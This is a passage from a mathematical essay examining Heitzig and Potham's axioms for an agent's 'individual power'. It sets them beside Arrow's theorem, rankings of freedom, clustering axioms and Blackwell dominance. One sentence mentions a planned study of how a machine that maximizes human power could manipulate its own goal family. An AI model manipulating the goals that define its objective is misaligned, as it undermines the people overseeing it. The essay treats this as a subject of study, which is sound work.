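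In 2025, Heitzig and Potham derived only the separable sum. They chose the power form so that a machine would behave the same if a new source of uncertainty lowered all chances of success by the same factor. They took ζ > 1 to make the machine reduce uncertainty, and called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The newer derivation replaces these three design choices with axioms about power itself, which a reader can accept or reject without considering machines.

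### How individual power does on the five requirements

From here to the end of the next subsection, the goals in each example are the final outcomes unless the text gives others, excluding any goal that already holds at the start. γ is so close to 1 that it makes no difference, except in examples about time. A free choice among k outcomes, each certain if chosen, then gives log₂ k bits, as it does for empowerment.

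| Requirement | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Met for perfect planners | Not met |
| Reliability | Met for outcomes that are goals | Met, if capability is a probability |
| Goal independence | Met | Met for goals, but not always for outcomes |
| Representation invariance | Depends on the goal family | Depends on the goal family |
| Horizon robustness | Met in finite games, for γ close enough to 1 | Not met |

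A perfect planner's capability for a goal is the highest probability of achieving it that any available option gives, so adding options can't lower it. But extra options can lower the power of people who make mistakes, by making the right option harder to pick.

Strict monotonicity fails in the same example as for empowerment. A person who can have a for sure or toss a coin between b and c gains a third option, a coin toss between a and b. The capabilities for a, b and c stay at 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Adding sets of outcomes to the goal family doesn't change this, because the person could already attain {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} for sure. The new option helps only people with graded preferences. A goal in Heitzig and Potham's sense either holds or doesn't, so no goal family can contain such preferences. Average optimal value increases with the new option because it averages over graded rewards.

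A measure can be neutral between goals without being neutral between outcomes. If the goals are {a} and {b, c}, a choice between a and b gives 1 bit of power, and a choice between b and c gives none.

The order of two situations with different delays can depend on γ. Suppose one situation leads to a single certain outcome one step away, and the other offers a free choice between two outcomes three steps away. With ζ = 2 the sums are γ² and 2γ⁶, so the choice gives more power if γ is above about 0.84 and less if it is below. In a finite game, the order can't keep changing as γ approaches 1, because under any fixed plan each capability is a polynomial in γ.

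### What the axioms leave open

The axioms allow any exponent ζ above 1, and the choice affects how the measure ranks people. Suppose a person has three buttons, each of which produces its own outcome with probability 0.6 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 0.2. The sum is 3 × 0.6^ζ, which is 1.08 at ζ = 2 and 0.84 at ζ = 2.5. For a person who gets the same outcome whatever they do, the sum is 1. So at ζ = 2.5 the measure assigns less power to the person with the three buttons than to a person with no influence over the outcome.

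Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly because of a symmetry between three cases with k possible outcomes:

- The person can bring about any of the outcomes for sure. Power is log₂ k.
- The same outcome occurs whatever the person does. Power is 0. On their interpretation, neither the person nor nature has any power here.
- Chance picks each outcome with probability 1/k whatever the person does. Power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. On their interpretation, nature has all the power.

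They argue that complete control by nature mirrors complete control by the person, so its score should be −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. They also give two formal advantages of this value. First, a modified version of empowerment, which they compare with individual power, becomes the mutual information between action and outcome minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Second, the measure is closely related to Rényi's entropy of order 2. The relation is exact when the person has no influence, since log₂ Σ p^ζ equals (1 − ζ) times Rényi's entropy of order ζ. At ζ = 2, the power of someone entirely subject to chance is therefore minus that entropy.

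The formal attractions are reasons of elegance. The symmetry argument is stronger, but only for someone who thinks of chance as an opponent. For anyone else, it is hard to see why a person without influence should have less power when the outcome is random than when it is fixed. Empowerment is 0 in both cases, and average optimal value with uniform rewards is 1/2 in both. Individual power differs between the two cases because of reliability preference, and it does so at every ζ above 1, so the symmetry argument settles only how large the difference should be.

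The capability axioms also allow recursions other than the one Heitzig and Potham chose. For example, the functions a(x) = x² and b(y) = γ√y meet the same conditions as the simplest pair. With them, a goal that the person attains in one step with probability p has capability γ√p instead of γp. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two certain outcomes should count for more than two coin tosses over four outcomes. Without the common factor γ^ζ, the sums are now 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (1/√2)^ζ for the coin tosses. These are equal at ζ = 2, and at ζ = 1.5 the coin tosses have the larger sum, about 2.38. I5 still holds, since it concerns capabilities. It yields a preference for higher probabilities only because Heitzig and Potham made the natural choice of a recursion in which capability is a discounted probability.

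The discount rate γ is also a free parameter. Heitzig and Potham list it with ζ among the normative parameters of their approach, and note that a lower γ gives more weight to goals that the person can attain soon.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worry more about the goal family. A badly chosen or manipulated list of goals distorts the score because some goals come in many more variants than others, and some are much broader. They consider fixing this by making every state a goal, which removes the separate list but makes the score depend on how finely the modeller divides up the states. Heitzig and Potham had already rejected a similar choice in 2025, in which each goal is a single final state, partly because it behaves badly when the model becomes more detailed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announce a companion manuscript on how a machine that maximizes individual power could manipulate the choice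 of its own goal family.

Finally, power depends on the model of the person's behaviour. With two sure outcomes to choose from, a perfect planner has 1 bit. Someone who would pick the intended one only three times in four has log₂(2 × 0.75²), or about 0.17 bits, at ζ = 2. In their 2025 definition, Heitzig and Potham assumed that people mix habit with imperfect planning and expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The 2026 axioms allow any model of behaviour. This makes the derivation more general, but analysts who agree on ζ, γ and the goals can still disagree about a person's power.

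### Does delay invariance ever apply?

Coverage causes a problem for the step that yields the power form. It requires the present state to lie in at least one goal, and the person's capability for that goal is exactly 1. Delay invariance (I6) compares two situations before and after a discount has shrunk all their capabilities. After the discount no capability is 1, so coverage rules out the resulting situations. If I6 is limited to situations that can arise, it therefore seems never to apply. It then excludes nothing, and f(x) = (x + x²)/2 satisfies I1 to I6, just as x² does. Heitzig and Potham do not address this in their proof, where they let all capabilities range from 0 to γ even though coverage requires every list to include a 1.

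One could instead read I6 as a condition on the formula, which must then satisfy it even for lists of numbers that no situation produces. The proof works on this reading. But the reason for accepting I6 is that an equal wait shouldn't affect which of two people has more power, and that reason doesn't apply to lists that no situation produces.

The derivation needs only a weaker condition than coverage. The proof uses coverage to ensure that at least one capability is above 0. If X could be 0, I7 would give F(0) = F(0) + F(Y), so F(Y) would be 0 for every Y unless F(0) is infinite. It is enough that at least one goal is attainable from each state. This holds, for example, if every final state lies in a goal and no other state does, because every play of the game ends in a final state. Adding a compulsory one-step wait before each of two situations then multiplies every capability by γ. Delay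 invariance applies to such cases, and since the rule must be the same for people with different discount rates, it yields the power form as before.

The weaker condition is close to the one in the 2025 version, where Heitzig and Potham required every course of events to fulfil at least one goal and gave a division of the final states into goals as an example. Its drawback is that it allows negative power. A single certain outcome two steps away, for example, has a power of 2ζ log₂ γ, which is below 0. Heitzig and Potham should be able to accept this, because other parts of their 2026 paper already rely on negative values. Their symmetry argument for ζ = 2 gives a power of −log₂ k to a person whose outcome depends entirely on chance, and their proof about combining the power of several people assumes that individual power can be any real number. Coverage rules out negative individual power,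 because the sum then always contains a 1.

Another repair is to keep coverage and reword the axiom to say that putting the same compulsory wait before two situations must not change their order. If the waiting state lies in a goal of its own, the wait adds a capability of 1 for that goal, lowers the capability for the goal that held before from 1 to γ, and multiplies all others by γ. The added 1 and the γ appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves the condition on the other capabilities that the proof needs. Both repairs preserve the power form without changing the formula.

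### Do capabilities multiply?

The step from I7 to the logarithm has a different problem, which is that it treats the capability for a combined goal as the product of the separate capabilities. This is correct for probabilities of independent events, but it can fail under discounting. Suppose a person can attain each of two goals for certain in one step, in independent parts of the situation. Each goal then has a capability of γ. The person can also attain both together in one step, so the combined goal has a capability of γ too, whereas the product is γ². More generally, if the goals take m and n steps and the first one attained stays attained, the combined capability is γ^max(m,n), whereas the product is γ^(m+n).

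The 2025 version counted a goal certain to be reached in one step as 1 instead of γ, so the product rule was right for one-step games, but the same error appears in two-step games.

The error can be calculated for two independent choices, one among m guaranteed outcomes and one among n, all one step away. If we ignore goals that already hold at the start, the separate scores are log₂ m + ζ log₂ γ and log₂ n + ζ log₂ γ. Each of the mn combined goals has a capability of γ, so the joint score is log₂(mn) + ζ log₂ γ. This exceeds the sum of the separate scores by ζ log₂(1/γ). With ζ = 2, the excess is 0.03 bits when γ is 0.99 and 0.30 bits when γ is 0.9.

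When γ is below 1, no measure meets both I7 and I1–I3, so replacing the logarithm with another function would not help. Suppose that each of two independent parts leads to one certain outcome, a single step away. The whole does too, so it has the same power as either part. I7 requires it to have twice as much, which is possible only if the power is 0. The same argument gives a power of 0 when the outcomes are two steps away. But the capability is γ in the first case and γ² in the second, and power must rise strictly with capability, so it cannot be 0 in both.

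As a result, individual power is no longer exactly additive, and the logarithm loses its justification. The ranking of situations by how much power they give a person stays the same, because I1 to I6, with I6 repaired, already order them by Σ C^ζ, and any increasing function of that sum gives the same order. The logarithm matters more when Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people. One of their axioms for this favours equality and concerns transfers of power from one person to another, and what counts as an equal transfer depends on the scale.

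Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, have come closest to a reply so far, in a November 2026 paper. They do not mention either problem, but they change the assumptions in ways that affect both. They replace coverage with the opposite condition, that no goal holds at the start, because otherwise an observer could identify a goal before anyone has acted. They let events end without fulfilling any goal, in which case power can fall to minus infinity. They also allow γ = 1 and use it in all their worked examples. Capability is then a plain probability, and the product rule is correct for independent parts in which the outcomes are final.

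With γ = 1, waiting no longer lowers capability, so I6 needs a different motivation. The 2025 paper already provides one, namely a risk that lowers all chances of success by the same factor. If such a risk leads to an outcome outside every goal, it multiplies all capabilities by the same factor, as I6 requires. On these assumptions, the steps from I1–I7 to individual power, including the logarithm, appear to hold, but the measure no longer depends on how long a person has to wait.

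## The expectation of conflict: lessons from social choice and rankings of freedom

The repaired axioms for individual power are consistent, since individual power satisfies them all. But individual power fails strict monotonicity, and its ranking of situations can change with the discount rate. Readers who know social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, may suspect that no measure could meet a fuller list of requirements. The suspicion goes back to 1951, when Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that no voting rule meets all of his conditions, which sound about as harmless as the five requirements on power. Economists also ran into problems when they later tried to rank menus by freedom of choice, a notion close to power.

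### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore gives a cycle instead of a ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. A rule here takes each voter's ranking and returns a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

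- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings the voters may have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y.

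If there are at least three alternatives, no rule meets all five.

One way to prove this is to look for groups of voters who always get their way. A group is decisive if the rule ranks one alternative above another whenever all the group's members do. By weak Pareto, the voters as a whole are decisive. Split any decisive group into two parts, G and H. Let everyone in G rank the alternatives xyz, everyone in H yzx, and all remaining voters zxy, which is Condorcet's pattern again. G and H both prefer y to z, so the rule ranks y above z. If it also ranks y above x, H prevails against everyone else. If it doesn't, x ranks at least as high as y and therefore above z, so G prevails against everyone else.

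A group that prevails against everyone else on one pair is decisive on all pairs. Suppose the rule ranks x above z when everyone in group G does and everyone else ranks z above x. Let G's members rank x above z and z above y, while all others rank z above both x and y. The rule ranks x above z because G prevails, and z above y because everyone agrees, so it ranks x above y. The others were free to rank x and y in either order. By independence, then, the rule ranks x above y whenever all of G's members do, whatever the others think, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs. So every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group, and repeated splitting ends with a single voter, who is a dictator.

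### Goals as voters

To apply the theorem to power, we can treat possible goals as voters and situations as alternatives. Each goal gives a ranking of situations by the probability with which the agent could attain it. A measure of power has to combine these rankings into one. This approach has precedents. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, note that one can treat the preferences a reasonable person might have as voters and the ranking of menus by freedom as the group's ranking. Heitzig and Potham modelled their conditions for combining capabilities on a 1952 paper by Marcus Fleming about combining people's welfare.

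Most of Arrow's conditions carry over easily. Weak Pareto becomes a mild demand for reliability sensitivity, namely that x gives more power than y if every goal is more attainable in x. A measure assigns a number to each situation, so its ranking can't contain a cycle. Neutrality between goals rules out a dictator. Part of independence is automatic, because a situation's score doesn't depend on which other situations it is compared with. The rest is a real restriction, since the measure can use only which goals are more attainable in x than in y, and not by how much.

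Unrestricted domain looks harder to carry over. Susan Hurley objected to a similar use of Arrow's theorem for moral values, because a moral value, unlike a person who can change their mind, can rank the alternatives in only one way. The same is true of goals, since how attainable a goal is in a given situation is a fact about that situation. However, there are enough different situations to produce every pattern of rankings. If an agent has one button for each goal, and each button attains its own goal with some freely chosen probability and otherwise attains nothing, then any list of capabilities belongs to some situation. There are also versions of Arrow's theorem for a single fixed set of rankings, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Parks and, independently, Kemp and Ng proved in 1976. These versions replace independence with the requirement that two pairs of alternatives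 with the same pattern of preferences get the same verdict.

If the measure is also neutral between goals, the contradiction takes only a few lines. Take three situations with these capabilities:

| Situation | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| z | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The same three numbers occur in x and y, so by neutrality x and y give equal power. Goal 1 is more attainable in y than in x, and goals 2 and 3 are less attainable. The same is true of z compared with x. If the comparison depends only on which goals are more attainable and which are less, z and x must also give equal power, and therefore so must z and y. But every goal is more attainable in z than in y, so z must give more power. The same construction works for any number of goals, provided there are at least two. Without neutrality, Arrow's theorem leaves only measures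 that rank by the attainability of a single goal whenever that attainability differs, which is too narrow for a measure of power in general.

### A common scale for all goals

The contradiction depends on ignoring the sizes of the differences. Compared with x, situation z gains 0.5 on goal 1 and loses 0.1 on each of the others, while y gains 0.4 and loses 0.2 on each. Adding up the capabilities gives 1.2 for x, 1.2 for y and 1.5 for z, so z ranks first. The sum is neutral, rises with every capability and never produces a cycle. It violates only the ban on using more than rankings.

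Arrow imposed the ban because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, since preferences can't be compared between people. Amartya Sen later showed that an impossibility remains even if we measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, as long as we can't compare these strengths between people. Probabilities can be compared, because a 0.6 chance is the same chance whether it is of reaching the coast or of finishing a book. Heitzig and Potham point out in a footnote that capability also has a natural range from 0 to 1, which avoids both the arbitrary choice of a utility function and "utility monsters", whose unbounded utilities outweigh everyone else's.

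Comparing levels of attainability between goals would be enough, even without adding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes voters who grade each alternative on a shared scale, such as good, acceptable or poor. If the number of voters is odd, ranking the alternatives by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. In the table, the median capabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, so z again comes first. Michael Morreau has shown that an impossibility result close to Arrow's returns if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. Capabilities avoid this problem as long as they are plain probabilities.

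The analogy with voting therefore doesn't establish impossibility, although it does show that a neutral measure of power can't rest on rankings alone. The common scale doesn't imply that a 0.6 chance of a peace treaty and a 0.6 chance of a cup of tea contribute equally to power; that follows from neutrality. The scale also doesn't determine how to combine capabilities. Their sum, the sum of their squares and their median all use it, but can rank the same cases differently.

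Average optimal value uses graded utilities instead of all-or-nothing goals. One could try to make these utilities comparable by rescaling every utility function so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. For an all-or-nothing goal, the rescaled expected utility is the probability of attaining it. Graded utilities can also be interpreted as probabilities. If b has a utility of 0.4, the agent is indifferent between getting b for sure and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. Averages of these rescaled utilities avoid Arrow's impossibility in the same way as sums of capabilities.

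But the scale then depends on which outcomes are in the model. Suppose there are two outcomes, a and b, and two equally weighted utility functions, u, which puts a at 1 and b at 0, and v, which puts a at 0 and b at 1. A menu with only a and a menu with only b both average 1/2. Now suppose the model also includes an outcome d that neither menu offers. Under v, the step from a to d is ten times the step from a to b, and under u, d lies between the other two. Rescaling v to run from 0 to 1 puts a at 0, b at 0.1 and d at 1, so the average for the menu with only b drops to 0.05 while the other stays at 1/2, even though capabilities for a and b have not changed.

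A distribution of utility functions that treats all outcomes alike would preserve this tie. But the weight each utility function gets would still depend on a convention for scaling it. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change what an agent with that function would do, but it gives the function ten times the weight in the average. So rescaled utilities avoid Arrow's theorem, but they depend on a convention that probabilities of attaining a goal don't need.

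### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) considered menus without any element of chance. A menu is a finite set of options, any one of which the agent can have for sure. They wanted to rank menus by how much freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three axioms:

- No-choice indifference: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
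- Growth: a choice between two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: if an option is in neither of two menus, adding it to both does not change their order.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts options.

The proof first shows that menus of equal size tie. For single options, this is no-choice indifference. Suppose it holds for menus with n options, and let A and B have n + 1 each. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves menus that tie by assumption, and putting it back preserves the tie by independence. If they share nothing, let C be A with one of its options replaced by one of B's. C shares an option with each menu, so it ties with both by the previous case, and A ties with B by transitivity.

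Menus with more options also offer more freedom. By growth, {x, y} offers more than {x}. Adding the same further options to both, one at a time, preserves this order, so adding y to any menu that contains x but not y increases freedom. If A has more options than B, then A offers more freedom than a part of A with as many options as B. That part ties with B, so A offers more freedom than B.

The theorem shows that only one ranking satisfies the axioms, and the measures of power agree with it. Empowerment, average optimal value with independent rewards, and individual power with outcomes as goals all rank menus of sure outcomes by the number of outcomes. But Pattanaik and Xu were uneasy about the result and called counting a "naive principle". A standard example is a traveller who might go by train, in a red car or in a blue car. The train alone offers as much freedom as the red car alone.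 If the blue car is added to both menus, independence implies that a choice between the two cars offers as much freedom as a choice between the blue car and the train. Most people would say that it offers less, but adding that judgement as a fourth axiom produces a contradiction.

Repairing the axioms so that variety counts isn't easy. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) examined several ways of making a freedom ranking sensitive to diversity without using preferences, and showed that each leads to impossibility results. Individual power can account for variety because its goals can be broader than single outcomes. If the goals are "by train" and "by road", the choice between train and car gives 1 bit and the choice between two cars gives none. This violates independence for options, although it satisfies Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom, which is about goals.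 The difficulty is then how to choose the goals.

Sen criticized the axioms on different grounds in several papers in the early 1990s, arguing that one can't judge how much freedom a menu offers without considering what people have reason to prefer. If freedom is measured by counting options, three options that everyone would find dreadful offer as much freedom as three that everyone would find wonderful.

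One response is to count only options that would be best on the menu according to at least one preference a reasonable person might have. If no reasonable person would rather hop home on one leg than walk, a choice between walking and hopping counts as one option, so the ranking violates Growth. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later characterized a ranking of this kind themselves. The result depends heavily on which preferences one admits. If one admits all of them, every option is best for somebody, so every option counts again. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, found that a related approach can produce either the counting rule or a ranking that gives no value to options the agent doesn't choose, depending on the collection of preferences.

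Sen's objection challenges neutrality, but how serious it is depends on what the measure is for. The ability to poison a well is a power even if no reasonable person would want to use it, and someone trying to predict an unknown agent can't ignore it. The objection is more serious for a machine that is supposed to help people by increasing their power, because giving someone more ways to ruin their life does little to help them.

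### An impossibility theorem for ranking sets

Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, proved that a person's ranking of six or more options from worst to best cannot be extended to a complete and transitive ranking of sets of those options that satisfies both of the following axioms. The first, due to Peter Gärdenfors, is that adding an option better than all of a set's members makes the set better, and adding one worse than all of them makes it worse. The second is that if set B is better than set C, adding the same new option to both does not reverse the order.

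The proof begins by showing that every set ties with the pair of its worst and best members. Take a set {a₁, …, aₖ}, listed from worst to best. By Gärdenfors's principle, {aₖ} is better than {a₂, …, aₖ}, so adding a₁ to both makes the pair {a₁, aₖ} at least as good as the whole set. Likewise, {a₁, …, aₖ₋₁} is better than {a₁}, so adding aₖ to both makes the whole set at least as good as the pair.

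If {a₄} were better than {a₂, a₅}, adding a₁ to both would make {a₁, a₄} at least as good as {a₁, a₂, a₅}. Since only the worst and best members matter, {a₁, …, a₄} would then be at least as good as {a₁, …, a₅}. That contradicts Gärdenfors's principle, because the larger set only adds an option better than all the others. So {a₂, a₅} is at least as good as {a₄}, and therefore better than {a₃}. Adding a₆ to both makes {a₂, a₅, a₆} at least as good as {a₃, a₆}, and hence {a₂, …, a₆} at least as good as {a₃, …, a₆}. This also contradicts the principle, because the larger set only adds an option worse than all the others.

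The theorem does not apply to power, because Kannai and Peleg assume that a tie-breaking device picks the final option from the set. An agent who chooses from the set can ignore a bad option, so adding one can't reduce the agent's power. Gärdenfors's principle therefore contradicts even weak monotonicity.

The axiom about common additions can also fail. If the device gives every member an equal chance and the options have utilities, a set with one option worth 4 is better than a set with options worth 1 and 6, whose average is 3.5. Adding an option worth 0 to both sets reverses the order, because the averages become 2 and about 2.33. The new option takes half of the probability in the first set but only a third in the second, and the axiom ignores this difference. As with Arrow's theorem, probabilities provide the information that the axioms leave out. Giving up completeness also avoids the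 conflict. Kannai and Peleg note that both axioms hold if one ranks A at least as high as B only when A's worst member is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best.

In some impossibility results the agent does the choosing, but these results concern the value of freedom. Gravel (1998), in *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, considers people who care about both the option they end up with and the menu they chose it from. He shows that, under certain consistency conditions, such preferences can be transitive only if freedom of choice has no intrinsic importance. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, derives a contradiction from five conditions. One is that a new option adds no intrinsic value if every rational person would rank it below the existing ones. A neutral measure of power need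 not satisfy this condition, since it doesn't treat any outcome as worse than another.

### Similar axioms for a different object

Research on clustering, the sorting of data points into groups, offers a precedent for how an impossibility can disappear. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a division into clusters. He proposed three conditions:

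- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the result.
- Richness: every possible division is the result for some distances.
- Consistency: the result does not change if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.

No function satisfies all three. By richness, one set of distances gives every point its own cluster, and another set puts some points in the same cluster. Multiplying the second set by a large enough number makes each of its distances greater than the corresponding distance in the first. By scale invariance, some points still share a cluster. But compared with the first set, points in different clusters have only moved farther apart, so by consistency every point must still have its own cluster.

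Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), traced the problem to consistency. Suppose the data form six clear clusters, which then move apart into three well-separated pairs. The six clusters may be as good as before, but a division into three is now better. Kleinberg's condition still requires the function to return the original six. Ackerman and Ben-David instead applied the conditions to measures that score any proposed clustering. Consistency then requires only that a clustering's score not get worse when its clusters become tighter and move apart, so another clustering's score can improve more.

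In this form the axioms are compatible, with richness applied only to clusterings that have more than one cluster and don't put every point in its own cluster. One measure that satisfies them divides each point's distance to the nearest cluster centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. Smaller values are better. Rescaling the distances doesn't change the ratios, and they can't increase when the clusters are tightened and moved apart. But the axioms also allow other measures, including some that double the score unless two particular points are in the same cluster, so Ackerman and Ben-David added an axiom that the score must not depend on the identity of the points.

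A measure of power is also a score, so it is closer to a measure of clustering quality than to a clustering function. This is encouraging for weak monotonicity, which only requires that a score not get worse, but less so for representation invariance, which requires scores to stay exactly the same when the description changes.

### Published results on power itself

There appears to be no published impossibility theorem for measures of an agent's power. The nearest recent work addresses related questions. Tarsney asks whether any numerical measure could predict which situations random agents will choose, rather than whether axioms are compatible. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) unifies existing measures of freedom of choice and voting power by treating them as special cases of one approach based on menus. In a yes-or-no vote, for example, a voter who can swing the result has the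 menu {Yes, No}, and a voter who can't has a menu with one option.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closer to claiming a conflict. It concerns an AI "oracle" that influences a human through messages, and it sets four conditions for a measure of power:

- It does not depend on a distribution over reward functions.
- It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, and not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
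- The oracle's power is zero if its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly if the human always complies.
- One can subtract power after a loss from power before it.

The paper uses separate measures for the human and the oracle. It argues that a single measure applied symmetrically to both would go wrong, because it could count the human's skill as the oracle's power or overlook a message whose only effect is to close off options. This argument is a reason to distinguish two kinds of power, but it doesn't bear directly on the five requirements, because the paper assumes that the human has one given utility function.

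The only conflict so far among axioms proposed specifically for power is between additivity and discounting in Heitzig and Potham's derivation, and it disappears when capability is a plain probability. To find out whether the five requirements conflict, one therefore has to examine the requirements themselves. Neutrality and representation invariance are the most obvious pair to check, since a count of options depends on how finely one lists them.

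## The view that only a partial ranking of power is objective

Looking for conflicts between requirements makes sense only if every situation should get a number. A measure that assigns numbers has to rank every pair of situations, however different they are. Tarsney thinks this requirement is too strong, because many pairs have no order unless one assumes something about the agent's goals.

### The dominance order

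One menu dominates another if every agent, whatever its utility function, can do at least as well with it as with the other. Suppose a new remote control opens a gate nine times in ten and an old one eight times in ten, and the agent may also leave the button alone. Someone who wants the gate open does better with the new remote. Someone who wants it shut leaves the button alone and does equally well with either. The new remote therefore dominates the old one. Its menu also contains everything on the old menu, because an agent who presses the new button with probability 8/9 has a 0.8 chance of opening the gate. If the agent had to press the button, someone who wanted the gate shut would do better with the old remote, so neither would dominate.

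In general, a menu M dominates a menu M′ exactly when M contains M′. If M contains M′, any agent's best lottery on M′ is also on M, so nobody does worse with M. For the converse, think of each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. Since agents can mix their options, a menu that contains two points also contains the line between them, and in a finite decision tree it includes its own boundary. The separating hyperplane theorem applies to sets of this kind. If a lottery l is on M′ but not on M, there are numbers u(o), one for each outcome, and a threshold t such that

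Σ l(o) · u(o) > t ≥ Σ m(o) · u(o) for every lottery m on M.

An agent with these numbers as its utility function does better with M′ than with M, so M doesn't dominate M′. In the earlier example of a real enlargement, utilities of 0.9, 1 and 0 for a, b and c give the new coin toss between a and b a higher expected utility than anything on the old menu.

Although there are infinitely many utility functions, a finite calculation can determine whether M dominates M′. For each deterministic strategy that produces a lottery on M′, the calculation checks whether some mixture of the lotteries on M has the same probabilities as that lottery.

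### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Statisticians have used a similar order for information since about 1950. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) considers a statistician who runs an experiment and then chooses an action, whose loss depends on which hypothesis is true. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every set of actions, it lets the statistician attain every combination of expected losses that the other allows. Blackwell used supporting hyperplanes to prove that this holds exactly when the first experiment is at least as good in every decision problem.

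A third equivalent condition is that one can produce the results of the less informative experiment by adding noise to those of the other, without knowing which hypothesis is true (Börgers 2023, *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*). In 1951 Blackwell proved this equivalence only for two hypotheses. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with a proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

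Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked. Suppose one medical test detects every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for half of all healthy people, while another never gives a false alarm but misses half of the cases. A doctor who must not miss a case wants the first test, and a doctor whose only treatment is dangerous wants the second. Both tests have a channel capacity of 0.32 bits, so capacity doesn't help either doctor choose. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that one can't choose between channels by capacity alone without knowing how they will be used. This also applies to empowerment, which is a channel capacity.

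An agent with power chooses what goes into a channel, whereas Blackwell's order compares channels for someone who observes what comes out. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) studies the input version of that order. Randomizing one channel's input can reproduce another channel if and only if the first channel's set of output lotteries, including mixtures, contains the second's. An agent with a dominating menu can therefore imitate the other agent perfectly by choosing randomly among its own actions. Nasser also proves that this condition is equivalent to the dominating channel giving at least as high a chance of getting a message across, whatever the possible messages and whatever fixed rule a receiver uses to read the outputs.

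### What inclusion and interiority predict

Tarsney asks how well power predicts the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. He imagines a random agent, whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution about which he assumes little. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, and gives none to indifference between all outcomes. If two situations are equally good for the agent, it chooses each with equal probability. A prediction counts only if it is right for every such distribution.

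Tarsney examines four relations between menus:

| Relation | Condition | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The larger menu contains the smaller one and more. | More likely to be the larger menu |
| Interiority | The smaller menu lies in the interior of the larger one. | The larger menu, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The larger menu contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and more. | At least as likely to be the larger menu |
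| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the smaller menu lies in the interior of the larger one. | More likely to be the larger menu |

One menu dominates another exactly when it includes every outcome in the other. Suppose an agent can choose between a menu with a and b and a menu with only a, and that ties between outcomes have probability zero. Half of all random agents prefer b and choose the larger menu. The other half prefer a, which both menus offer, so they toss a coin to choose a menu. Agents therefore choose the larger menu three quarters of the time.

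Tarsney argues that inclusion covers some familiar examples of things useful for almost any goal. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink a menu, since the agent can ignore the information. Someone betting on a coin toss wins with probability 1/2, but if they can look at the coin first, they can win for certain, lose for certain or bet as before.

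Interiority gives a stronger prediction because the larger menu extends the smaller one in every direction. Compare the earlier three buttons, each of which produces its own outcome with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2, with a lottery in which chance picks each outcome with probability 1/3. Every agent who isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers the buttons, and would even take a risk to get them. Let the agent's worst outcome have utility 0, its best 1 and the middle one x. The buttons are worth 0.6 + 0.2x and the lottery (1 + x)/3. If getting the buttons involves a risk p of ending up with the worst outcome, the agent should take the risk whenever

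(1 − p)(0.6 + 0.2x) > (1 + x)/3.

This is true for every x between 0 and 1 if p is below 1/6. So we can predict that any such agent would accept a 15% risk to get the buttons, even if we don't know which outcome it wants.

But few pairs satisfy interiority. If even one option on the smaller menu gives some outcome zero probability, that option is on the boundary of the set of all lotteries and can't be in the interior of any menu.

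### Relabelling the outcomes

Neither inclusion nor interiority ranks a free choice among a thousand outcomes above a menu that guarantees a single outcome outside the thousand, because some agents want only that outcome. Permuted inclusion relabels the single outcome as one of the thousand, which neutrality would allow. But after this relabeling, we can no longer be certain that random agents choose the larger menu more often.

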